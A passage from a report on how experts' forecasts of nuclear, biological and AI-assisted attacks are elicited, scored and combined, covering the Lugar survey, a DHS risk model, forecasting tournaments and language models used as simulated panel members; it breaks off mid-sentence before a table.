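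Lugar also wrote that the combined risk of all four attacks was "as high as 50%" over five years and as much as 70% over ten. He warned that nobody could calculate it by compounding the separate answers, because the risks aren't independent, but he didn't explain where his figures came from, and Booker and colleagues couldn't reproduce them. Compounding the medians as if the risks were independent gives 48% and 67%, so his staff may have used roughly that method despite his warning.

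Lugar acknowledged the survey's limits and said it wasn't a scientific poll. Few who cited it mentioned this. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that mentioned the survey by mid-2023 and classed only 14 as critical of it. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024), where they work, quotes a 2005 paper by Pinker that presented the survey's 29.2% estimate for an attack anywhere in the world as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States. Righetti writes that the experts estimated a 50% likelihood of an attack within five years, although Lugar never asked them for a combined figure.

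### What a quiet decade says about a forecast

An expert who put the chance of a nuclear attack within a decade at 20% also put the chance of no attack at 80%, so a decade without one is only weak evidence against her. Suppose we initially trust her as much as a colleague who said 1%. After the decade passes without an attack, our confidence that the colleague is the better forecaster should rise from 50% to only 55%. If she had said 90%, it would have risen to 91%. Because no attack occurred, the four experts who said 100% were wrong.

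Booker and colleagues calculated how likely a quiet period was under different answers:

| Stated probability of an attack | Chance of no attack in one period | Chance of no attack in four periods |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 81% |
| 15% | 85% | 52% |
| 25% | 75% | 32% |
| 55% | 45% | 4% |
| 95% | 5% | less than 0.001% |

The last column is for the five-year questions. It assumes that the risk stayed the same for 20 years, which Lugar never asked the experts to assume.

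Booker and colleagues conclude that the experts predicted poorly. They note that the average five-year answers imply a 44% to 61% chance of 15 years without a given type of attack, which they compare to flipping a coin. That seems too harsh, since a forecast that gave the actual outcome a 50% chance hasn't failed. The four forecasts are harder to defend together. If the risks were independent, the average ten-year answers imply only a 20% chance that none of the attacks would happen, and the medians imply 33%. But the risks may be linked, since a group that can carry out one kind of attack may be able to carry out another, and this would make a decade with no attacks somewhat more likely.

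When Booker and colleagues updated the whole set of answers to reflect that no nuclear attack had occurred, the average ten-year estimate fell from 29.2% to 23.2%. They offer this only as an illustration, but it shows how much a panel's starting opinion still matters after ten years of evidence.

Some of the high answers may have expressed ignorance rather than a forecast. About 12% of the answers on attacks fell between 50% and 59%, roughly three times as many as in the ranges just above and below. Booker and colleagues suspect that many of these experts said exactly 50%. People sometimes say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea, and averaging counts those answers as predictions of serious danger.

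Scoring individual experts on the absence of an attack would be a mistake, because until one happened, the weights would favour those who gave low estimates.

### A better test in the same survey

Lugar also asked how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons. The median answers were two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, and no other country had followed by early 2025, when the twenty-year period ended. The five-year answers were fairly accurate, but 69 of the 77 experts who answered the ten-year question expected at least two new nuclear states, as did 60 of the 63 who answered the twenty-year question.

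These counts are more informative than the absence of an attack, because an expert who expected ten new nuclear states was further off than one who expected two. They also show an error that nearly the whole panel shared. That error makes it more plausible that the attack probabilities were also too high, but doesn't prove it.

How the experts were selected may explain part of it. Lugar chose people whose opinions he valued, and 79% of them thought their country spent too little on preventing proliferation, while none thought it spent too much. Booker and colleagues quote Carl Bialik of the *Wall Street Journal*, who argued in 2005 that experts on a danger naturally tend to overstate it because a greater danger makes their expertise more valuable.

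Lugar promised not to attribute answers and published only bar charts, so nobody can check whether the three experts who expected fewer than two new nuclear states in twenty years also gave lower probabilities of attack. Booker and colleagues point out that he could have listed each person's answers under a label such as "A" or "B". That would have kept the names secret and allowed researchers to score the experts twenty years later.

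### Later forecasts of an attack

Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) used a Delphi study to ask experts about the chance of a large biological attack within ten years. Their article in *Science*, *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, starts from the premise that to judge the security risks of biological research, a government first needs to know how likely bioweapons are to threaten it and how likely someone is to misuse legitimate research.

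The ten years ended in 2025 without a known attack of that kind. As with the Lugar survey, this counts heavily only against members who were nearly certain of an attack.

Some forecasts can't be scored even this well. *World at Risk*, the 2008 report of a US commission on weapons of mass destruction, predicted that "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", a terrorist attack with such a weapon was "more likely than not" by the end of 2013 (quoted in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*). No attack came, but the commission's defenders can say that the world acted. To make the forecast testable, the commission would have had to specify which actions it meant and give one probability with them and another without.

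### The government's bioterrorism model

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by risk to help the government set priorities. The department represented attacks as event trees, diagrams of successive choices and events with a probability on each branch. Intelligence analysts supplied the probabilities of the terrorists' choices, and the department estimated casualties using models of how each agent would spread and how doctors would respond.

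The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) lists mathematical and statistical mistakes, needlessly complicated models with more detail than the data could support, and doubts about how the department modelled terrorists' behaviour. On the last point, a January 2008 draft stated that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

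For example, suppose analysts think that terrorists planning an attack have a 70% chance of choosing agent A, which would kill 1,000 people, and a 30% chance of choosing agent B, which would kill 800. The expected number of deaths is 940. The government then stockpiles a vaccine that would cut deaths from agent A to 100. If the probabilities stay fixed, expected deaths fall to 310, a saving of 630 lives. If the terrorists hear about the vaccine and switch to agent B, expected deaths fall only to 800, a saving of 140.

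The draft recommended models in which terrorists observe the defences and pick the attack that best serves their aims. It also advised against using the assessment for decisions until the department had corrected it.

The Department of Homeland Security's *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008) replies that the analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they gave their probabilities. Stephen Pollock, a member of the committee, had said in a meeting that this was possible. The department also objected that the committee's alternative assumed terrorists always know which choice will do the most damage, when even the government couldn't always predict that after ten years of modelling. A realistic model would have to include what terrorists believe an attack would achieve, and intelligence agencies have even less evidence about that than about what terrorists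 do.

An analyst can take a clever adversary into account when she says 70%, but her estimate assumes the defences in place at the time, so she has to give a new one once the government stockpiles the vaccine. The committee's approach avoids this problem but assumes that attackers notice everything and can switch without effort or expense. In the example, the result is 310 if terrorists never react and 800 if they always do, and the true figure is probably somewhere in between. A panel on AI safeguards could report both figures, or ask experts for the probability of each choice before and after the safeguard.

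The department and the committee also argued over units. The department had divided each agent's risk by the total, so that the risks added up to 100. Its customers in the White House wanted priorities, and relative risks were enough to set them. The committee objected that relative risks hid how large the risks were. Relative risks also can't be checked against the number of attacks, because they would be the same if every attack were ten times as likely.

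The department had a stronger case against some of the committee's other criticisms. It said that only one of the alleged mathematical errors was real, and that this error did not affect the results. It also said that the committee had reviewed a disease model proposed for 2008 instead of the one used in 2006. A simpler analysis that the department ran alongside the main one confirmed 75% to 80% of the rankings. This gives some reassurance about the arithmetic, but less about the judgements if both analyses used the same people's opinions. The department was more conciliatory in public. The Department of Homeland Security's *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* said that the department valued the review and would adopt the recommendations it found credible and substantiated.

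### Two panels that took the test

Terrorist attacks in general are common enough to count, so organisers can score experts on them. Two of the panels that Calleo reanalysed to study related test questions included this kind of scoring. On the political violence panel, 15 experts answered all 21 test questions, which covered terrorist attacks, insurgencies and deadly conflicts in eight regions between the 1970s and 2016. All 15 had calibration scores below 0.001. The three experts with the most informative answers were also the worst calibrated.

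The optimised weighting gave one expert 98.2% of the weight and another 1.8%. The first expert scored just under 0.001, and so received nearly all the weight for being the least badly calibrated. With a fixed cut-off of 0.01, nobody would have received any weight, which would have alerted the organisers to the problem. An optimised cut-off hides this problem because it always leaves at least one expert in the pool.

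Allowing for related questions raises the leading expert's score to 0.047 and lowers their weight to 85%. Under other reasonable assumptions about how the questions are related, the score ranges from 0.011 to 0.100. The panel as a whole is judged badly calibrated under all of these assumptions.

The assumptions matter more for the panel on terrorism and conflict, in which eight experts answered 18 questions. One expert scored 0.083 and six scored below 0.001. The remaining one, whom Calleo calls Ex4, scored 0.015, low enough to fail at the usual threshold of 0.05. Ex4's corrected score depends on what the analyst assumes:

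| Treatment of related questions | Ex4's calibration score |
|---|---|
| All questions independent | 0.015 |
| Related by type of quantity, region and period | 0.079 |
| The same, but relatedness fades faster | 0.043 |
| The same, but relatedness fades more slowly | 0.145 |
| Related only by type of quantity | 0.017 |

Nobody can tell from the data which of these is right, so an organiser who chose one after seeing the scores could decide whether Ex4 passes. The correction that Calleo uses as his baseline raises Ex4's weight from 14% to 22%. But the pool does worse with it, as its combined score on the test questions falls from 0.93 to 0.64 when he applies the corrected scoring to both versions.

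Of the 23 experts in these two analyses, only one passed at 0.05 without a correction. Some of the questions were about past decades, so they partly tested how well people remember statistics. Still, the experts gave narrow ranges for things that researchers routinely count, which is a reason to distrust narrow ranges for attacks that have never happened.

### Where scores would help

Weighting experts by their scores can reduce disagreement when some of them do well on the test. The organisers had a reason to give one or two experts more weight than the rest on the terrorism and conflict panel. They had no such reason on the political violence panel, where giving one expert nearly all the weight made the panel's view look more settled than it was. When everyone fails the test, it is better to say so and use equal weights, because overconfident experts who disagree at least produce a wide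 range.

The shortage of outcomes is harder to overcome. Organisers can ask about more common events, such as attacks of all kinds or countries acquiring nuclear weapons, but these questions test only part of the knowledge required. An expert who correctly expected few new nuclear states may understand governments well but know nothing about lone terrorists.

Secrecy is a better argument for scoring experts than against it, because when analysts can't reveal their reasoning, outsiders may have only their record to judge. Lugar left out officials then serving in the administration, who presumably had the best access to intelligence. The Department of Homeland Security did use intelligence analysts, but outsiders couldn't examine their evidence, and the department and its reviewers even disagreed about when the reviewers had received the full assessment. An agency could test such analysts on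 questions with classified answers and publish their scores under labels instead of names.

Experts' scores on questions about attack counts are weak evidence of whether they can predict how attackers will respond to a new defence. Testing that would require questions about past responses. An organiser could ask how the numbers of hijackings and other kidnappings changed after airports installed metal detectors in the 1970s. There are few such cases, and specialists already know the best ones, but an expert who expects attackers to carry on as before would probably do badly on them.

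## Very small probabilities and outcomes that never arrive

An expert who is good at predicting how many terrorist attacks a region will suffer may still be unable to tell a yearly risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%. Few people get practice estimating probabilities that small, and those who misjudge them rarely find out.

### How people misjudge small numbers

An expert who thinks in whole percentages has to round 0.3% to 0% or 1%. Suppose she believes that the risk of an epidemic is 0.3% without an AI capability and 1.5% with it, but answers 1% and 2%. Rounding has more than tripled her baseline and reduced her estimate of AI's effect from a fivefold increase to a twofold one. The same rounding would hardly matter for a forecast near 30%.

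*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* lists finer-grained response scales as one way to make forecasts of unique events more accurate. The Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass atrocities, also defends asking experts for exact numbers, citing a four-year forecasting experiment. But that experiment covered geopolitics in general, so it is weak evidence that people can make fine distinctions below 1%.

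People can also adjust too little when the size of a risk changes. Organisers can check for this by asking about different periods. At a constant rate, 0.3% a year comes to about 3% over a decade, and 1.5% a year comes to 14%. An expert who says 1% for both next year and the next decade either thinks that almost all the danger falls in the first year or, more likely, is using 1% to mean "very unlikely" in both answers. When Parry and colleagues' forecasters imagined ten times as many novices succeeding in the laboratory, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak only roughly quadrupled. Obstacles outside the laboratory may explain most of that difference, but some forecasters may also have adjusted too little.

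Overconfidence causes larger relative errors in the probabilities of more extreme outcomes. Suppose an expert's beliefs follow a bell curve that is only two thirds as wide as it should be. The truth will exceed her 95% quantile 14% of the time instead of 5%, nearly three times as often as it should. It will exceed her 99.9% quantile 2% of the time instead of 0.1%, or 20 times as often. About three quarters of the experts in past panels were already poorly calibrated at less extreme quantiles. Ten test questions provide almost no information about the far tail. If an expert's 99% quantile is right, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten answers will exceed it. If answers actually exceed it 5% of the time, the chance is still 60%.

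### Odds and percentages

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of disasters that could kill much or all of humanity. The institute also surveyed the public. A reader's comment on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* points out that the public's estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when the researchers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. A drop of that size would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

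The units may not be the only cause. The reader argued that percentages remind people of events like elections, with chances between 5% and 95%, while odds remind them of lotteries. Another commenter suspected that the examples mattered more, because the odds question listed many very unlikely events for comparison. An experiment could separate the two explanations by putting the lightning deaths next to the percentages and the coin flips next to the odds.

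An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on experts, because most had settled views, and on superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change estimates by a factor of 1,000. A factor of ten would still matter to a panel on AI. If using odds made every expert's estimates ten times lower, the estimated uplift would still be fivefold, but the difference would fall from 1.2 percentage points to 0.12, and the estimated number of lives saved by a safeguard would also be ten times lower.

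*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better ways of eliciting low probabilities among the institute's five research priorities after the tournament. The institute's later review of the tournament's short-term questions still listed such methods as future work. Some of its researchers have compared formats for more ordinary quantities. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 people each answer the same two sets of questions twice, weeks or months apart, once with probabilities and once with quantiles. This design can expose contradictions. For example, a person might put her 95% quantile for novices' success rate at 10% in one survey, but give a 20% chance in the other that more than 10% succeed.

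Until someone finds a format that works, organisers can show each answer in both forms ("0.3%, or 3 in 1,000") and offer comparison events that cover the whole scale. They can also give half the panel one format and half the other. If the two halves' estimates differ by a factor of ten, readers should know that before they debate how much weight to give each expert.

Analysts sometimes try to correct distorted probabilities afterwards. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) discusses a widely used formula that works on odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

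> corrected odds = a × (stated odds)ᵇ

The analyst estimates a and b from questions with known answers. With a = 1 and b = 1.1, a forecast of 30% becomes 28%, but a forecast of 0.3% becomes 0.17%. An analyst who only has test questions with mid-range probabilities could hardly tell whether b is 1 or 1.1, yet using 1.1 instead of 1 nearly halves the estimated risk of an epidemic.

### A million market forecasts

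On ordinary questions, readers can take large groups' probabilities at face value. A 2026 PNAS study by Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues, earlier circulated as a preprint called *The knowability of the future*, analysed 1,014,122 forecasts covering ten years and twelve subjects. The forecasts came from the forecasting platform Metaculus and three prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Overall, events with a stated probability of p% happened about p% of the time.

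According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the platforms' forecasts were well calibrated by a quarter of the way through a contract's life. They later became more accurate, mostly because participants got better at separating the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. But the forecasts were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for those involving elections. An AI-assisted attack most resembles the subjects where the forecasts were too high.

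A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little, as Decker (2026) argues in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* If 50 threats each have a 1.9% chance of occurring and another 50 each have a 0.1% chance, a forecaster who says 1% for all of them is well calibrated on average, but a government couldn't use the forecasts to decide which threats to prepare for.

Markets also have trouble with small probabilities when contracts take a long time to settle. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a large human-caused epidemic starts within a year, and it trades at 1.5 cents. A trader who is sure the risk is only 0.3% can bet against it by paying 98.5 cents for a contract that pays $1 if there is no epidemic. Her expected profit is 1.2 cents, or about 1.2% for the year, which may be less than a savings account pays. If the price were 0.3 cents and she thought the risk was 1.5%, she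 could expect to make five times her money. Traders therefore have much more reason to correct a price that is too low than one that is too high.

Prediction markets may be poorly suited to forecasting disease. In *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) found that the markets did worse than simple baselines, and they note that traders are self-selected and usually know little epidemiology.

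### How long it would take to see who is right

Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, the two medians from the 2025 biorisk survey. A year without an epidemic is only 1.012 times as likely if the first expert is right (0.997/0.985), while a year with one is five times as likely if the second is right. It would therefore take about 133 years without an epidemic to offset the evidence from one year with an epidemic.

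To find out how quickly the evidence builds up, take the logarithms of these ratios and average them. If the true risk is 1.5%, the average evidence per year in favour of the second expert is:

> 0.015 × ln(0.015 ÷ 0.003) + 0.985 × ln(0.985 ÷ 0.997) = 0.0122

Evidence of 20 to 1 means that what happened was 20 times as likely under one expert's forecast as under the other's. The logarithm of 20 is 3.00, so reaching it takes an average of 3.00 ÷ 0.0122, or about 250 independent years. If the true risk is 0.3%, the average evidence for the first expert is:

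> 0.003 × ln(0.003 ÷ 0.015) + 0.997 × ln(0.997 ÷ 0.985) = 0.0072

That takes about 410 years. It takes longer because the evidence for a low risk is mostly years without an attack, and each one adds little.

These are averages, so even 250 years might not be enough. If the true risk is 1.5%, the evidence reaches 20 to 1 by then only if at least four epidemics have occurred, which has about a 50% chance. After a single decade, the average evidence is only 1.13 to 1. The years would also have to be alike, but AI models now change several times a year.

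The Brier score has an additional weakness, because squared errors barely differ when the forecasts are this small:

| Brier score (lower is better) | Expert who says 0.3% | Expert who says 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Year without an epidemic | 0.00002 | 0.00045 |
| Year with an epidemic | 1.988 | 1.940 |
| Average if the true risk is 1.5% | 0.02984 | 0.02955 |
| Average if the true risk is 0.3% | 0.00598 | 0.00627 |

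The Brier score treats the gap between 0.3% and 1.5% like the gap between 50% and 51.2%, because both are 1.2 points wide. In each case, the expert who gives the true probability scores better by an average of 0.0003. But for a government deciding how much vaccine to buy, the first gap is a fivefold difference in risk and the second is negligible. The logarithmic score does distinguish them. If the higher number is true in each case, its average penalty for the error is about 42 times as large for the expert who says 0.3% as for the one who says 50%. However, if the true risk is 1.5% a year, 86% of decades will pass without an epidemic, and in all of them the expert who said 0.3% will have the better score under either rule.

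Organisers can gather evidence faster by asking about many rare events at once. About 250 unrelated questions, each with a true probability of 1.5%, would be as informative as asking one such question every year for 250 years, and they could all resolve within a year. If the events were ten times as likely, about 23 questions would be enough to separate an expert who says 3% from one who says 15%. These questions would show whether an expert can handle small probabilities in general, but not whether she knows how many people want to start an epidemic.

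Scoring a forecast also requires being able to tell whether the event has happened. Open Philanthropy cites a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would come into use between 1972 and 1988, which nobody can score without deciding what counts as reliable. A panel that forecasts human-caused epidemics could have the same problem if scientists never agree on an outbreak's origin.

### Judging long-range forecasts by short-range ones

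Since the outcomes take centuries, an organiser might trust whoever does best on questions that resolve within a few years. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly tested this idea. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants debated in stages and could earn money for accurate forecasts and for persuading others.

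The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. A sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

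The overall tie hides a difference on AI, where both groups expected too little:

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

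If these four questions were independent, the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on how fast AI improved, and if they amount to a single question, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

Climate technology progressed more slowly than either group forecast. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. An organiser who tested them in only one field would have been confident about which group forecast better, but the answer would have depended on the field.

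The correlations between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so the results give no reason to prefer 1% or 6% as the probability of extinction. A weak relationship could still exist, because each person's score is partly luck, which makes the measured correlation closer to zero. Expecting little to happen also improved people's scores on many of the questions. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

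The experts and superforecasters may differ for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where extinction risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. They may share a general view that civilisation is fragile. They may also use small numbers differently, since someone who won't write anything below 1% will give high estimates for every unlikely risk.

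Forecasters can disagree about which danger is larger. The superforecasters' estimates imply that nuclear war is 7.4 times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. A reader of the institute's announcement contrasted this with the philosopher Toby Ord's guess in *The Precipice*, which puts the nuclear risk at a thirtieth of the pathogen risk. Ord's definition is somewhat broader, but that hardly explains a more than 200-fold difference, and no short-term question is likely to settle the disagreement.

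More answers will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Naming a judge in advance makes a vague event scorable, but forecasters then have to predict what Bostrom will say as well as how AI will develop.

### Predicting another panel's answer

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. One alternative is reciprocal scoring. The organisers convene two panels that can't communicate, and score each member on how close her estimate is to the other panel's median. If an expert believes the other panel is careful and well informed, her best prediction of its answer is usually her own best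 estimate of the truth, so she has a reason to work hard on a question that may never resolve.

The organisers can score everyone within days. They can also score both halves of a conditional question, such as the risk if a company releases a model and the risk if it doesn't, even though only one of those conditions will occur.

The tournament gave bonuses for predicting the other participants' forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Weighting participants by this skill would therefore have lowered the estimated risk, while weighting them by accuracy on the 38 resolved questions would have given no consistent reason to move the estimate either way. It isn't clear that the lower estimate would be closer to the truth. People with typical views may find it easier to predict what others think, and those who predicted others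 well may have noticed that most participants were sceptical without having better grounds for scepticism themselves.

The method fails when an expert knows something that others don't. If she has seen a new model design a virus and thinks the risk is 3%, but expects the other panel to say 0.3%, she gets the best score by answering 0.3%. And if both panels overlook the same route to an attack, such as a criminal hiring a commercial laboratory that doesn't screen its customers, they can score perfectly by agreeing on an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten.

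### Answers that are more popular than expected

Peer-prediction methods also score people against one another, but some are designed to find knowledge that only a minority has. In a version developed by Drazen Prelec of MIT, each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The organisers choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect others to agree. Those who know better usually know the mistake is common, so they expect to be outnumbered. The right answer then gets more votes than people predicted, even if most people choose the wrong one.

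The organisers of an AI panel could ask 100 virologists whether a novice with a current model could complete a particular laboratory step. If 30 say yes, but the panel predicted on average that only 15 would, the method chooses yes. The method makes most sense for questions like this, where some people have tried the step or watched others try it. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the yearly probability of an epidemic.

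A simpler method scores each expert on how close her estimates are to the panel's average over many questions. If the experts' errors are independent, the average is usually more accurate than most of the experts, so those who stay near it are probably accurate too. Organisers want shortcuts like this because it takes time to see who is skilled. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* describes a US intelligence tournament with seasons of six to eight months, which left the research teams little time to identify good forecasters.

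Both methods fail when all the experts share a mistake. If every virologist assumes that an attacker has to do the laboratory work personally, nobody votes for the alternative or predicts that others will, so Prelec's method cannot pick it out. Scoring by closeness to the average then rewards those who hold the assumption most firmly. Prelec's method can also fail when a minority wrongly believes it is well informed. If the 30 virologists who said yes had all read the same exaggerated company report, and knew that few colleagues had seen it, their answer would be surprisingly popular and the method would select it even though it was wrong.

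### Logical consistency

Organisers can test whether an expert's answers are consistent without knowing any outcome. Suppose she gives AI a 50% chance of passing a test, and puts the risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if AI passes and 0.3% if it fails. Her overall estimate of the risk has to be 0.9%, halfway between the two. If she says 0.3%, at least one of her four numbers is wrong. In coherence weighting, organisers ask for several related probabilities and give less weight to experts whose answers conflict. They can also adjust each expert's answers to the nearest consistent set before combining them.

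The reasoning behind coherence weighting is that careless or confused people contradict themselves more often, and it has some support. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* cites work by Karvetski and colleagues on coherence weighting alongside other attempts to improve on a simple average while keeping the benefits of a crowd. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* lists adjustments that increased accuracy, including one from a 2018 study in which Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami made intelligence analysts' probabilities consistent.

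When probabilities are small, the organisers have to choose the measure of inconsistency carefully. The expert above is off by only 0.6 percentage points, which would look trivial next to a 5-point conflict in someone's answers about an election. But her stated overall risk is a third of what her other answers imply. Measuring the conflict as a ratio or in log-odds avoids the Brier score's problem of making large relative differences between small probabilities look trivial.

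Consistent answers can still all be wrong. If an expert multiplied her two conditional risks by ten, to 15% and 3%, an overall risk of 9% would still be consistent with them. Experts cited in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) think there is a 0.3% chance that AI will contribute to a catastrophe by 2030, and a 2% chance that it will do so by 2050. Both figures work out at a little under 0.1% a year, so they are compatible. But a whole panel could get a perfect coherence score while assuming a nearly constant yearly risk, which would be strange for a technology that is improving this fast, unless safeguards improve at about the same pace.

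### Distance from the consensus

SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the ransomware panel, looks at whether experts who are far from the consensus give wider ranges. An expert who expects three times as many attacks as her colleagues, and knows that they are competent, has some reason to doubt her estimate. If the outliers give wide ranges, the panel's members seem to recognize the limits of their knowledge. An outlier with a very narrow range either is overconfident or has evidence that the rest of the panel should hear.

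Murray and colleagues found that the nine ransomware experts varied greatly in how confident they were, so the widths of their ranges differ enough to compare. But with only nine experts, and one distance and one width for each, the correlation between distance and width would have to be about 0.67 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Each expert gave 50 estimates, but these add less information than 50 independent estimates would, because someone who gives narrow ranges on one question probably does so on the next.

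The test can also succeed merely because larger estimates tend to have wider ranges. An expert who expects 1,000 attacks a year will almost always give a wider range than one who expects ten. Organisers should therefore measure both the distance and the width in proportion to the estimate.

Passing the test shows that an expert is modest about disagreeing with colleagues, which is useful only if the colleagues are roughly right. If a panel had shared the assumption behind Japan's hazard maps before the Tohoku earthquake, the test would not have revealed the error, and a geologist who was rightly confident in the evidence against that assumption would have failed.

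## Using language models as panel members

Most ways of scoring experts need more answers than people have time to give. A language model can answer thousands of questions in a day, so organisers can measure its accuracy much more precisely. Ten test questions can't reliably separate a well-calibrated expert from one whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 80% of the time. On 1,000 independent questions, a model with that fault would nearly always have a hit rate between 77% and 83%, clearly below 90%.

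Models are also cheap. Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware panel with five simulated experts in 11 minutes, for $11. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a Delphi panel made up only of models in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They wanted probabilities for safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to release, and they liked that outsiders could rerun the panel.

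### Why a model's score can mislead

A model may answer a test question correctly because the answer was in its training data or is available through web search. This could happen with Active Site's trial results, which are now public. Lorenz and Fritz checked for this problem by asking two models to recall how well various AI agents had done on the hacking benchmark Cybench. The models were wrong by 18.9 and 13.4 percentage points on average. When they were given other agents' scores to reason from, their average errors fell to 4.5 and 4.9 points, so memory alone doesn't explain their accuracy. Questions that nobody can answer yet are still the safest ones to use for testing.

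The same miscalibration lowers Cooke's calibration score more on a longer test. A model whose 90% ranges contain the truth 85% of the time, with no tendency to be too high or too low, would score about 0.00002 on 1,000 questions. It would get almost no weight beside human experts who made larger calibration errors on ten questions. Calleo repeats a warning from the guide to Cooke's method that scores from different numbers of questions aren't comparable.

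Like a person's answer, a model's depends on how the question is worded, but it also depends on the instructions given with the question. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared a range of prompts in its second study. After correction for multiple comparisons, only one prompt, written by a superforecaster, had a significant effect, and it made the forecasts worse. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving models recent news improved their forecasts on some subjects and harmed them on others, partly because the models gave rumours too much weight. An organiser who tests a model with one prompt may therefore not learn how well it forecasts with another.

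### SaferAI's simulated experts

SaferAI needed thousands of estimates for nine cyberattack scenarios but had a human panel for only the ransomware scenario. Murray and colleagues therefore wrote five fictional expert profiles and gave each to the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with the baseline figures.

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, were up to 70% lower. Because of these differences, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

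The close match on probabilities is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because both panels started from the same baselines. If the baseline is 70% and everyone expects AI to help, all the answers have to fall between 70% and 100%.

The simulated experts differed less from one another than the humans did, which could mean real agreement or the same opinion repeated five times. They sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI, although they had been told in the prompt that it could do everything the weaker one could. The humans' total rose steadily as capability increased, perhaps because they saw all the tasks at once. Murray and colleagues think the simulated experts may underestimate total risk. The other eight scenarios had no human panel for comparison, only one expert who looked for implausible values.

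### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz ran a full Delphi study with language models in every role. Five copies of a model, each with a profile such as malware analyst or compliance officer, answered separately and gave reasons. Another copy summarised the answers without attributing them, and the five then answered again.

Since the target questions have no known answers, Lorenz and Fritz used tests that any good estimator should pass. They hid one AI agent's result on a security benchmark and asked language models to estimate it from the other agents' results. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average, while guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When they hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between the models' estimates and the true scores fell sharply, as expected if the models had been using those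 names. On SaferAI's earlier malware questions, GPT-5.1 differed from one human group by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by almost 17.

These are good results, but estimating an agent's score from similar agents' scores is much easier than estimating what criminals will do. The models' ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. In a repeat of a human panel on melting ice sheets, both models' median estimates for 2050 under high warming were about half the humans'.

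The ransomware questions show how much depends on the choice of model. These are the median final answers for the most capable AI in the study:

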